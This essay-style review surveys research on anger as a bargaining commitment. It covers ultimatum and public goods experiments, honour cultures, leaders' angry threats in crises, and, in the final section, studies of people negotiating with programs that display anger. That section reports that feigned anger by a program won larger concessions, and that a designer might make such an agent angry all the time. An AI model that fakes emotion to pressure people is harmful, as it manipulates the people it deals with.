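The evidence that anger reduced sellers' effort is weaker than the evidence that it failed to win concessions. Telling buyers to express anger did not significantly reduce sellers' effort. Jang and Bottom found a link only when they compared sellers by how much anger each seller saw, and a seller who disliked the buyer for some other reason might both see more anger and do less work.

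Campagna, Mislin and Bottom (2019), in *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust*, found in five studies that negotiators who used anger as a tactic felt guilty about how they had treated the other person and thought that person trusted them less. They then cooperated more when carrying out the deal, even when this left them worse off. *Anger and Moral Emotions in Negotiation* distinguishes tactical from authentic anger and reports that expressing tactical anger made people feel worse about the negotiation.

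Guilt of this kind is less of a problem for Frank's Jones, who really is outraged and probably thinks that Smith deserves it. It matters more to the calm responder who fakes anger to get a better offer, because she may give back part of what she gained. Both risk retaliation, because an opponent who gives in to anger he believes is real still has a reason to get even secretly.

This may be why Sinaceur and Tiedens, as The Psychologist reports, suggested that showing anger is best suited to short, one-off negotiations. In a longer relationship, a negotiator has more to lose from the resentment her anger causes. One-off negotiations are also where a threat depends most on anger to be credible.

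### Provoking someone with a temper

Having a temper protects someone only if other people would rather not provoke it. In the 2006 football World Cup final, Italy's Marco Materazzi insulted the sister of France's Zinedine Zidane. Zidane head-butted him and was sent off, and Italy won. The economists Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas named *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions* (2014) after the incident, and tested whether people deliberately anger their opponents when anger will make those opponents play worse.

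Live Science's *Getting Others Mad May Be a Winning Strategy* describes two experiments. In one, 140 male students competed in pairs for $5, which went to whoever squeezed a device harder. Between rounds, one man in each pair could make the other do up to 20 minutes of boring, unpaid work, and earned 50 cents for every five minutes he assigned. In the other, 120 men had the same option before a computerised duel. Players took turns choosing to shoot or step closer, which improved their aim but gave the opponent a chance to shoot first.

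| | Strength contest | Duel |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned the full 20 minutes | 45% | 63% |
| Assigned no work | 20% | 6% |
| Average effect on earnings of assigning 20 minutes | Lost $1.45 | Gained $0.28 |

Men squeezed harder in the strength contest if they learned just before it that they had to do 20 minutes of work. In the duel, the share who shot first was 70 percent among those who got this news just before playing and 25 percent among those with less work to do. Anger apparently made the first group impatient, and they fired from too far away.

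The fee for assigning work was the same in both games, so greed alone doesn't explain why more men assigned the full amount before the duel than before the strength contest. They seem to have anticipated how anger would affect their opponents' performance. The strength contest supports the argument that having a temper is useful, since men treated their opponents better when making them angry would backfire. In the duel, the same foresight made a temper a disadvantage, because more men chose to provoke their opponents.

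The worker's advantage in strength disappeared if he heard about the task ten minutes before the contest. The ultimatum responders in Maastricht also became more willing to accept low offers after a similar wait. An opponent who controls the timing of bad news can therefore deliver it early if anger would make his rival stronger, or at the last moment if anger would make his rival careless.

In *Anger Impairs Strategic Behavior*, Castagnetti, Proto and Sofianos found more evidence that anger interferes with strategic thinking. They made some participants angry before a beauty contest, a game in which players choose numbers and do best by predicting what the others will choose. The angry participants chose numbers further from the best response and earned significantly less. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they selected a chance result.

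Frank's briefcase example has the same weakness. Jones's readiness to go to court deters Smith, but suppose a rival would earn $1,000 if Jones were in court instead of at work on the day of an important sale. The rival can take the briefcase, pay the court's penalty, and still profit if the penalty is small enough. A man who cared only about money would have given up the briefcase and gone to the sale.

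## Experiments on punishment in group cooperation

When two people bargain, an angry responder keeps whatever she gains from her temper. In a group, someone whose anger frightens a cheat into behaving better also helps the other members, who may have done nothing to stop him. Economists study this with the public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much of her own money to put into a shared fund.

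### The public goods game

In a common version, four players start with 20 tokens each. For every token a player contributes, all four players, including the contributor, get 0.4 tokens each. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 of a token, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A free rider who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends up with 44.

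Many experiments add a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and can assign them punishment points. Each point takes 3 tokens from its target and 1 from the player who assigns it. The free rider earned 12 tokens more than he would have by contributing, so the others must assign him at least five points to leave him worse off.

| | Free rider | Contributor who punishes | Each other contributor |
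|---|---|---|---|
| He contributes after all | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| He free rides, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| He free rides, one contributor assigns five points | 29 | 19 | 24 |

If the potential free rider knows beforehand that one contributor would get angry enough to buy five punishment points, he contributes and she never has to punish him. She gains 8 tokens as a result, but so does each of the other two contributors. If he doesn't know and keeps his tokens, she alone pays to punish him. A calm contributor therefore does at least as well as she does, and better whenever she has to punish.

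Each contributor would therefore prefer someone else to punish cheats, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. Elster (2005), in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, argues that punishment could overcome this problem too. The group could, for example, punish members who let cheats off, although someone would then have to bear the burden of punishing those members. Anger may be a simpler solution, but only if people get satisfaction from hurting the cheat themselves. Someone who just wants to see the cheat suffer can wait for another angry person to punish him.

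### Altruistic punishment among strangers

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used these payoffs in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), the best-known experiment on the subject. Their 240 students played six rounds with punishment and six without. Nobody met the same person twice, so if a free rider behaved better after being punished, only his future groups could benefit. Fehr and Gächter therefore called the punishment altruistic. The word describes who benefits, so it can apply even to a punisher who wants only revenge.

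More than four in five students punished somebody at least once, and most of the punishment came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. When students could punish each other, contributions rose over the rounds, and by the last round roughly three quarters of the students were contributing at least 15 of their 20 tokens. Without punishment, contributions fell, and by the last round roughly three quarters were contributing 5 or fewer.

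Contributions changed as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had been punished. This is the most interesting result for the commitment argument, because the students apparently expected strangers to pay to punish them, even though a calculating stranger would have had no reason to.

Fehr and Gächter thought that anger made the threat of punishment believable. They asked students to imagine contributing 16 tokens, seeing two others contribute 14 and 18, and then running into the fourth member, who had contributed 2. Nearly half rated their anger at 6 or 7 out of 7. When the other contributions were only 3 to 7 tokens, fewer than a fifth rated it that high. Students also expected others to be angry with them if they free rode.

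These answers concern an imagined meeting, and people may be bad at predicting their feelings. *Do humans really punish altruistically* (2013) makes this objection to experiments in which bystanders can pay to punish someone for treating a third person unfairly. In its own experiment, which tried to avoid such problems, victims punished but witnesses did not, and the witnesses felt envy more than anger. This finding challenges Fehr and Gächter's result less than it challenges the bystander experiments, because a contributor in their game is one of the free rider's victims.

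Contributing more also did not make the students richer. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) lists this experiment among several in which punishment lowered average earnings, since both the punisher and her target lose money.

### Do winners punish?

Dreber and colleagues tested punishment in pairs instead of groups. They had 104 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. A player could cooperate by paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 (3 in another version), or defect by taking 1 unit from the partner. Some students could also pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

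| Partner's gain from cooperation | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Punishment as a share of choices | Average payoff without punishment | Average payoff with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 3 units | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.86 | 0.90 |

An act of cooperation adds 1 or 2 units to the pair's total, defection only moves a unit from one player to the other, and punishment reduces the total by 5. Students rarely punished, but their punishments still used up most or all of the gains from the extra cooperation. Dreber and colleagues found that the option to punish made no significant difference to average payoffs in either version.

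Individual punishers did badly. In the first version, the five students who earned the most never punished anyone. This alone would not count against Frank's argument, because someone with a well-known temper should rarely need to use it. But Dreber and colleagues also looked at what students did immediately after a partner defected. Those more likely to punish earned less, while the top earners tended to defect in return and resume cooperating when the partner did.

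However, the design gave students little chance to benefit from having a temper. They met anonymously and changed partners after each series of rounds, so a new partner learned about a student's temper only when she acted on it. She could also retaliate more cheaply by defecting. Punishing cost her 2 units more than defecting, counting the unit she would have gained by defecting, and cost her partner only 3 more.

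*When Punishment Pays* objects that retaliating by refusing to cooperate works only in pairs. In a group, a player who stops contributing hurts everyone, including those who contributed, whereas a punishment point hurts only the free rider. This is a good reason not to apply the slogan "winners don't punish" to groups, but it doesn't answer the case against punishment between two people, where most of the arguments for anger as a commitment device began.

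### When the target strikes back

Free riders in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could not take revenge on the people who punished them, though outside the laboratory they often can. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a stage in which players who had lost points could punish their punishers. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

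Hirshleifer's condition that the angry person must move last does not hold here, so a free rider's own temper can deter contributors from punishing him.

Some people also punish those who contributed more than they did, even when the game has no separate stage for revenge. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) called this antisocial punishment in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, after running the public goods game with 16 groups of participants around the world. People in some places punished only low contributors, but elsewhere they punished high contributors just as much, sometimes enough to cancel the effect of punishment on cooperation.

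*Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* reports that students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many students paid to punish people who had been more generous than they were. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 percent of the tokens, depending on the place. Begley also reports these figures in *Human nature the world over not so fast*.

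Begley describes the antisocial punishment as revenge by freeloaders against the people who had punished them. This is plausible because a free rider who has just lost tokens may suspect that a high contributor was responsible. Others may dislike generous people for making them look stingy. Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. The correlation doesn't show which came first, but it suggests that anger supports cooperation only where people broadly agree on who deserves that anger.

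### Longer games

Punishers spend tokens immediately, whereas the cooperation they produce may last. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), economists at Nottingham suspected that earlier experiments had been too short. Suppose a contributor has to assign a free rider five punishment points in each of the first six rounds before he gives in. She spends 30 tokens and then gains 8 in every later round. In a 10-round game she gets back 32 tokens, barely more than she spent, but in a 50-round game she gets back 352.

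Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of these two lengths in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), keeping the same groups together throughout. In the 50-round games, groups that could punish contributed more, soon had little need to punish, and earned much more than groups that couldn't. Gächter told Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, that "punishment just works as a threat" because freeloaders know there are punishers around.

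This is deterrence, but it is weak evidence for anger, because a patient, selfish player could also spend 30 tokens to get back 352, much as Schelling's insurance company fights small claims. The last round is more revealing, because punishment can no longer improve anyone's behaviour in later rounds. According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, some players tried free riding in that round and others still punished, so earnings fell.

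The long-run gains also depend on whether punished players can retaliate. Engelmann and Nikiforakis compared three conditions over 30 rounds. Punishment raised earnings when players could not retaliate, but they found no such gain when players could take revenge and had more freedom over whom to punish and when. Longer games give players more time to take revenge as well as to learn to cooperate.

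### Punishment in 360 versions of the game

These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. They recruited 7,100 people online and ran 360 versions of the game, in pairs that differed only in whether they allowed punishment. They ran the first 320 versions with one group each, then checked the results by running 40 new versions with 8 to 12 groups each.

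Earnings were measured on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens contributed, first 320 versions | 73% | 80% |
| Share of tokens contributed, 40 new versions | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings, first 320 versions | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Earnings, 40 new versions | 0.72 | 0.68 |

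Punishment therefore increased contributions but slightly reduced average earnings, although the fall in earnings in the new versions narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect on earnings varied widely among the new versions, with punishment raising them from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best case and lowering them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst. Chance probably exaggerates these extremes, since Alsobay and colleagues attribute only about a third of the variation between versions to real differences.

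Communication consistently improved the effect of punishment and was more than three times as useful as any other feature for predicting earnings in games with punishment. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that chatting lets a group agree on what it expects and whom to punish, which could prevent both arbitrary punishment and revenge. The harm a punisher could do per coin spent made almost no difference to the predictions, although this ratio helps determine whether a temper deters anyone in Friedman and Singh's vengeance model. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model may have missed the ratio's effect.

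An earlier meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange (2013) covered 18 societies. According to the review *Punishment*, the meta-analysis found that punishment increased cooperation more in wealthier, high-trust societies, but also found signs that journals had favoured studies with positive results. Alsobay and colleagues avoided that problem by reporting every version they ran. They didn't compare societies, so their averages may overstate the benefits of punishment where antisocial punishment is common.

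### Whether a reputation for punishing repays the punisher

Since most of the benefit of punishment goes to the group, a punisher may need some other reward. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people who punish selfishness earn more trust from those who see it. The model assumes that punishing is usually less of a sacrifice for trustworthy people, who may, for example, gain more from the victim's gratitude or have more allies to protect them from retaliation.

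Suppose that half of all strangers are trustworthy, and that 60 percent of trustworthy people would lose little by punishing, compared with only 20 percent of the rest. If people punish only when they would lose little by it, three quarters of punishers are trustworthy, compared with a third of those who don't punish. Someone who gains 1 from a trustworthy partner and loses 2 to an untrustworthy one is better off accepting punishers and rejecting everyone else. The prospect of being accepted as a partner gives people a reason to punish even when deterrence alone would not make up for what they lose by punishing.

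Jordan and colleagues let participants pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with a third person. Each participant then played a trust game with an observer, who could send the participant money. The experimenters tripled whatever the observer sent, and the participant decided how much to return. Observers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers, and punishers returned 8 percentage points more than non-punishers did.

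If the observer has a dollar, the extra 16 cents sent to a punisher triples to 48. A punisher who returns a third of that keeps 32 cents, so she comes out ahead if punishing cost her less than 32 cents. The reward was smaller when participants could also share money. Observers then sent punishers only 4 points more than non-punishers, and punishers were no more trustworthy. Observers sent 37 points more to people who had shared than to those who hadn't, so someone who wants to be trusted would usually do better to be generous than to punish.

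Punishment can also lose its value as a signal. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* combined four experiments in which 3,099 people decided whether to split $20 evenly with someone else. When a third party was paid for punishing them, the odds of an even split fell to about a fifth of what they were otherwise. Payment makes the threat of punishment more believable, but it also gives the punisher a reason to punish fair people. The threat then does little to encourage fairness, just as unconditional hatred deterred nobody in Hirshleifer's account.

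Jordan and colleagues found that people trust punishers, but the punishers were bystanders, so the finding may not extend to people angry about a wrong done to themselves. In *Why we don't always punish*, participants were more willing to choose a partner who had punished on someone else's behalf than one who had punished as the victim. They preferred partners who had compensated the victim to both kinds of punisher. Someone who makes a sacrifice to avenge a wrong to herself may be showing only that she looks after her own interests.

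Punishing without hesitation doesn't seem to earn extra trust either. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* found that ignoring the cost to oneself makes helpers, but not punishers, seem more trustworthy. Frank's argument doesn't depend on that trust, because Jones's temper only has to make people afraid to rob him.

A trust game can't measure the fear a punisher inspires. That fear may benefit her more than trust does, and if cheats learn to avoid her in particular, she doesn't have to share the benefit as she would in a public goods game. *Both Loved and Feared* reports that people see punishers as both formidable and likeable, but suggests that only dominant individuals may be able to benefit from this. Someone strong or well connected can punish with less risk of retaliation, while a weaker person may suffer the full consequences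 before anyone learns to fear her.

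## Evidence from honour cultures and international crises

Retaliation in a laboratory game takes away a few tokens. Among feuding clans or hostile states, it can kill, and a fearsome reputation may protect a herd or a border. But researchers can't randomly assign tempers to clans or presidents, so it is harder to tell whether temper caused what they observe. Historical records also leave out the thefts and invasions that nobody dared to attempt, which are the best evidence of deterrence.

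### Why herders might need a temper

In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that a reputation for violence is most useful to people whose property is easy to steal and whose state is too weak to protect it. Herders are their main example, because a thief can drive off a family's animals in one night, whereas a farmer's land is much harder to steal. Where no sheriff is within reach, a herder is safer if everyone believes he would hunt down a thief.

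A herder can't wait for a theft to prove that he would retaliate, because one raid might ruin him. So he responds violently to insults, and thieves can guess what he would do if they stole a cow. His neighbours also despise anyone who lets an insult pass. In Fessler and Quintelier's terms, his anger is a subjective commitment and the prospect of disgrace is an objective one.

Nisbett and Cohen used this theory to explain why white men in the American South killed each other more often than those in the North. Many early settlers there were Scots-Irish, whose ancestors had herded animals in lawless parts of Britain and Ireland. They argued that the norm outlived the herding because parents went on teaching it. They pointed out that the South had more killings that grew out of arguments, but not more during robberies and similar crimes. Southerners were also more likely than other Americans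 to approve of violence in answer to an insult or in defence of themselves and their homes, but not of violence in general.

### The insult experiments

In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues (1996) tested how white male students from the North and South at the University of Michigan reacted to an insult. An accomplice bumped into some of them in a narrow corridor and swore at them. Observers saw more amusement than anger in about two thirds of the insulted northerners, but in only 15 percent of the southerners.

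In a second experiment, levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79 percent in insulted southerners and 42 percent in southerners who had not been insulted. In a third, a very large man walked straight at each student in a corridor too narrow for both. Uninsulted southerners stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, while insulted southerners waited until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to northerners in either experiment. Insulted southerners also tended to think that a witness would consider them less manly.

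The researchers chose at random whom to insult, so the insult must have caused the southerners' reactions. But they couldn't choose who grew up in the South, so the experiments don't show that herding, or even a code of honour, made southerners different. Southerners who choose to study in Michigan may also be unusual. The experiments didn't test whether a reputation for reacting this way prevents insults. Southerners who had not been insulted gave way sooner than northerners did, at nine feet, which may be a small hint that it does, perhaps because people who expect an insult to end in a fight have a reason to be polite.

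Cohen and Nisbett (1997) also sent American employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to killing a man in a fight over his honour. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically to this applicant than those in the North did, but not to one who had stolen cars. The letters were the same in every region, so the difference must come from the employers or their surroundings. If someone who avenges an insult can still find work, he has less to lose by carrying out a threat, and others have more reason to believe it.

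### Herding and homicide

Evidence that herding is responsible comes from comparing parts of the rural South. Nisbett and Andrew Reaves found higher homicide rates among white men in the hilly and dry areas, which suited herding, than in the wetter plains, where people grew crops. But Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin argued in *Herding and Homicide* (2000) that the difference came from problems in the analysis, and found no reliable difference after correcting those problems.

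In *A History of Violence*, Pauline Grosjean (2014) found that Southern counties where more Scots-Irish people had settled by the end of the eighteenth century have more homicides today. She found no such link outside the South. Grosjean argues that the code of honour lasted where institutions were weak and faded where they were strong. This fits Nisbett and Cohen's theory, but the settlers chose where to live, and those places may have been violent for other reasons.

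Yiming Cao, Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2021) compared societies worldwide in *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*. People descended from herders said they were more willing to take revenge, and their societies had more frequent and more severe conflicts. American history can't explain a worldwide pattern. But herders often live on dry land, where people have other reasons to fight, such as water, and statistical controls may not remove all such differences.

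### Whether honour deters anyone

Honour cultures have more violence than other places, which is awkward for the view that they exist to deter attacks. Nisbett and Cohen could reply that killings over insults are needed to maintain a reputation that prevents thefts. Homicide rates can't settle this, and a better test would compare how many animals thieves take from feared and unfeared herders under the same weak state.

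Even if feared herders lose fewer animals, their society may not benefit. Thieves may instead rob a milder neighbour, who then needs a temper too. Once every herder has one, none stands out as a man to avoid, but all still have to fight over insults. A temper could therefore protect each man who acquires it and leave them all worse off than if none had one.

Studies of feuding societies come closer to measuring whether revenge benefits the avenger. Napoleon Chagnon (1988) reported that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had taken part in a killing had more than twice as many wives and about three times as many children as other men of their age. He thought a reputation for swift retaliation discouraged attacks. Critics such as Brian Ferguson objected that Chagnon counted only living men, which left out killers who had themselves been killed.

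Stephen Beckerman and colleagues (2009) found no such advantage among the Waorani of Ecuador, who had one of the highest homicide rates anthropologists have recorded. The more aggressive warriors had no more wives or children than milder men, and their wives and children did not live longer. Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the spacing of revenge raids may explain the difference from the Yanomamö, since a warrior needs some years of peace to benefit from his reputation. Neither study can show whether killing affected how many children a man had. But the Waorani case suggests that models should not end with the victim's revenge, because one act of revenge usually led to another.

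### Leaders' anger in 184 crises

Like herders, governments have no police force to protect them from each other. Yoon (2024), in *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, asked whether leaders' threats work better when they also express anger. Yoon collected 5,807 paragraph-long statements that leaders made about their opponents in 184 crises between pairs of states from 1946 to 1996. The statements by foreign leaders came from broadcasts that an American intelligence service had transcribed and translated.

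Yoon coded anger and threats separately. Explicit words, metaphors, insults and accusations of wrongdoing could all count as anger. Jimmy Carter expressed anger without making a threat when he said in 1980 that Americans were outraged by Iran's seizure of hostages. The acting president of Azerbaijan made a threat without expressing anger in 1992, when he described his army's modern equipment and said that without a political solution the army would have to protect the country's territory. Two assistants who did not know the aim of the study agreed with Yoon's coding 83 to 94 percent of the time.

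A leader's anger score is the share of his statements that expressed anger, and his threat score is the share that contained a threat. Leaders who said nothing in public scored zero on both. Yoon found that threats by the state that started the crisis were more strongly associated with winning when its leader expressed more anger. The effect was small. When the anger score rose by one standard deviation, from 0.08 to 0.23, the estimated effect of threats on the chance of winning rose by about 1 percentage point. Yoon could not detect any effect of threats at anger scores below about 0.15.

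The result also depends on fairly few angry leaders. In almost half of the crises, neither leader made a public statement, and a related analysis of 176 crises contains only 43 anger scores above zero. The result held when Yoon measured anger by counting words from a standard list, but became statistically weak when Yoon dropped either accusations or explicit expressions of anger from the original measure.

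A leader who cares more about an issue may both get angrier and fight harder, so anger could accompany success without causing it. Yoon controlled for military power, the level of violence, whether the dispute concerned security, and several other differences between crises. Leaders of stronger states did not express more anger, and winners did not get angrier as the crisis neared its end. Both findings make it less likely that leaders vented their anger because they expected to win. But these checks can't measure how much a leader privately cared about winning.

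The results for defenders fit the commitment argument less well. A state whose opponent started the crisis is in much the same position as Jones in Frank's example after his briefcase is stolen, yet Yoon found no reliable sign that anger made defenders' threats more effective. Yoon suggests that defenders' threats are already fairly believable and that challengers expect defenders to be angry. Defenders did express more anger than challengers, especially at the start of a crisis. The analysis tests only whether anger helps during a crisis, because the data exclude cases where fear of a neighbour's anger prevented one.

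*Anger Expressions and Coercive Credibility in International Crises* (Yoon 2025), published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, combines an analysis of leaders' statements with an experiment on how people judge an angry leader.

### An angry Russian leader

In that experiment, 1,012 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in 2040, in which an American ship and a Russian ship, both carrying sensitive military technology, collide. The Russian leader then threatens to use force unless the United States backs down. Half of the participants read that he "yells in outrage" and says America's treatment of Russia has angered him, while the others read that he makes the same threat in a calm, measured voice. Before and after reading the threat, all participants estimated the chance that Russia would use force.

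| Russian leader | Estimate before the threat | Estimate after the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 53.1% | 65.2% |
| Calm | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The angry leader also seemed less sensitive to losses. 59.1 percent of participants thought he would accept 3,000 military casualties if he was angry, compared with 48.5 percent if he was calm. Participants who read about the angry leader were about 7 percentage points more certain of their estimates.

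This is good evidence that reading about anger makes people think a threat is more serious. It is weaker evidence that calm threats backfire, which is how Yoon interprets the fall of 3.2 points, because no group read the threat without a description of the leader's mood. In earlier experiments that didn't describe the leader's mood, threats made people think the other side was more likely to fight. Participants in this experiment may have taken the mention of a calm voice as a sign that the leader wasn't serious.

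Yoon expected anger to work mainly by making the leader seem willing to accept the losses of a war. That impression accounts for only an estimated 10.7 percent of anger's effect on how likely people thought force was, and a fairly small violation of the model's assumptions could eliminate even that. Anger also made people think that the technology mattered more to Russia and that the Russian public would punish the leader for backing down. Some of the effect may therefore come from what anger reveals about the leader's interests, much as an angry buyer of mobile phones seemed close to his limit.

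The experiment did not ask participants whether the United States should give in. They felt more afraid after reading about the angry leader, but their hostility rose by more than their fear. A threat can become more believable and still fail if it makes the other side more determined to resist. The participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake. Yoon found little sign that education, income, age or sex changed the effect, which makes it more plausible that politicians would react similarly, but the experiment did not test politicians.

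### Angry threats and a leader's own public

Anger could also bind a leader by making it more damaging to back down. Political scientists define audience costs as the penalty a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and failing to carry it out. In Yoon's second experiment, 2,959 Americans read about a country that invades its neighbour. The American president stays out, threatens to intervene but doesn't, or threatens to intervene and follows through. In each version he is either furious or calm.

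Participants then judged how much his conduct would make other countries believe future American threats. The figures below are changes in that judgement on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Angry president | Calm president |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation lost by backing down instead of carrying out the threat | 0.428 | 0.381 |
| Reputation gained by threatening and fighting instead of staying out | 0.339 | 0.259 |

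Anger raised the reputational loss from backing down by about an eighth and the gain from fighting by almost a third. The effect came mainly from hawks, the quarter of participants most favourable to military force. Yoon found no reliable difference among doves, the least favourable quarter.

But anger did not clearly raise audience costs, the approval a president loses by making an empty threat instead of staying out. Among hawks, the loss was 13.7 points if the president was angry and 10.5 points if he was calm. Among doves, the losses were 17.1 and 12.1 points. Neither difference between angry and calm presidents was statistically significant, although the groups may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

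Anger also reduced the approval that presidents gained from doves by carrying out a threat. Compared with staying out, threatening and then fighting raised doves' approval of a calm president by 22.7 points, but of an angry one by only 7.3. A president who depends on doves would therefore have less political reason to carry out a threat made in anger than one made calmly. If anger does commit leaders to their threats, this experiment gives little reason to think that it does so through voters.

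### The madman theory

A leader might gain still more by seeming irrational as well as angry. Richard Nixon called this the madman theory and told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. The idea builds on Schelling's point that being seen as rational can be a handicap.

In October 1969, Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that the Soviet Union would notice and press North Vietnam to compromise. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri found no sign that the alert changed Soviet policy on Vietnam. One case can't show that feigning madness never works, and Soviet leaders may have noticed the alert without believing that Nixon was mad.

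Muammar Gaddafi's threat to fight to the end was believable and true, but it didn't protect him. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, he furiously declared that he would rather die a martyr than give up power. Yoon recounts that Western observers called him a dangerous nut who might take his country down with him. Within a month Western aircraft were bombing his forces, and rebels killed him that October.

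*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2021) used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. Leaders with this reputation had more trouble deterring challenges. Once a crisis began, the reputation sometimes helped them and sometimes harmed them. These are correlations, and a leader may have gained the reputation because he was often in disputes. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) avoided that problem by using survey experiments, and found that seeming mad gives leaders some advantage over foreign opponents but makes them less popular at home.

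Hirshleifer's point that unconditional hatred deters nobody may explain why madness works less well than anger. A leader who might attack anyway gives his opponent less reason to concede, and perhaps a reason to strike first. Yoon reports a related argument by the political scientist Seanon Wong about leaders known as hotheads. They get angry at the guilty and the innocent alike, so opponents learn little from their anger about any particular dispute. Yoon replies that a known hothead might still frighten opponents into moderating their demands. That could work if they had some way of keeping him calm, but McManus's finding on deterrence suggests that they often challenge him instead.

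### Emotion and bargaining failure

An emotion can also affect bargaining by changing how well people think ahead. Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017), in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, studied a different commitment problem from the one anger is supposed to solve. A state whose rival is growing stronger may fight now because the rival can't credibly promise to be generous later.

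For example, two states must divide 10 units this year and another 10 next year, and one of them is weakening. If the weakening state fights now, it has an 80 percent chance of taking all 20 units and loses 3 in the fighting whether or not it wins, so it can expect 13 from war. If it waits, its rival will be strong enough next year to leave it only 1. Even if the rival offers it all 10 units this year, peace gives it only 11, so a state that thinks ahead will fight. A state that considers only this year will accept the 10 units, because it expects only 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 from war.

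In two laboratory experiments, Renshon and his colleagues measured emotional arousal by participants' skin conductance, which increases when people sweat. Participants rejected offers when they expected their opponent to become more powerful. But arousal interfered with this reasoning, so the researchers suggest that aroused people are less prone to conflict caused by an opponent's expected rise in power. According to Yoon, the aroused bargainers earned less but avoided fights.

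These results are compatible with the finding that angry responders reject more offers in ultimatum games. Skin conductance measures arousal, which can come from anger, fear or excitement. The experiments also concern offers that people reject because of what will happen later, not because of how the proposer has just treated them. Still, the results weaken the assumption that emotion always makes people more willing to fight. They also suggest a problem with angry threats, because the target has to think ahead to predict what an angry opponent will do, and the threat may leave him too agitated to do this well.

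Anger can also make it harder for each side to learn what the other wants. *Anger and Political Conflict Dynamics*, by Schnakenberg and Wayne, presents a formal model of two groups that are unsure of each other's intentions and get angry when the other's actions leave them worse off than they expected. If one group becomes more prone to anger, it attacks more readily, but its attacks reveal less about whether it is hostile by nature, because they may only show that it was angry. The other group therefore responds less aggressively. Deterrence would have the same effect, but through fear of the angrier group rather than uncertainty about its intentions.

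## Experiments with artificial agents

Researchers can give a computer program a temper and rerun the same interaction, which they can't do with a president in a crisis. In some experiments, people bargain with a program that looks or sounds angry. In others, language models, the programs behind chatbots, play economic games under the influence of an emotion. In some simulations, agents evolve moods of their own.

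As with people, anger pays as a commitment only if the agent would retaliate at a loss and others know this beforehand.

### People bargaining with an angry program

In van Kleef's experiment with mobile phones, the students believed that the angry buyer was another student. In 2011, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, repeated it with 150 students who knew that the buyer was a program. The program displayed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in typed remarks or on an animated face. These are the points that students conceded on average between the first round and the last:

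| Program's display | Typed remarks | Animated face | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 180 | 128 | 151 |
| None | 111 | 91 | 100 |
| Happy | 44 | 55 | 48 |

Students conceded about three times as much to an angry program as to a happy one, a difference very unlikely to be chance. The comparison with the unemotional program matters more for the commitment argument, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16). The analysis also excludes 24 students who reached a deal before the last round, on the grounds that they were probably not taking the task seriously. Some of them may have settled early because of the program's display, so excluding them could distort the comparison in either direction.

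If the effect is real, mimicking anger worked, because the angry program followed the same script of offers as the calm one. De Melo and colleagues noted that if a program met each person only once, and the person wasn't the more powerful side, its designer might as well make it angry all the time. But people usually deal with the same partner again.

In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation*, Antos, de Melo and colleagues (2011) had people negotiate with several programs and then choose one to trust with some of their resources. Among the programs that showed emotion, people generally preferred those whose displays matched their negotiating behavior. Displays that carried no useful new information had little influence on the bargaining. A program that looks angry but then concedes may therefore lose later business, much as unconvincing anger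 harms a human bargainer.

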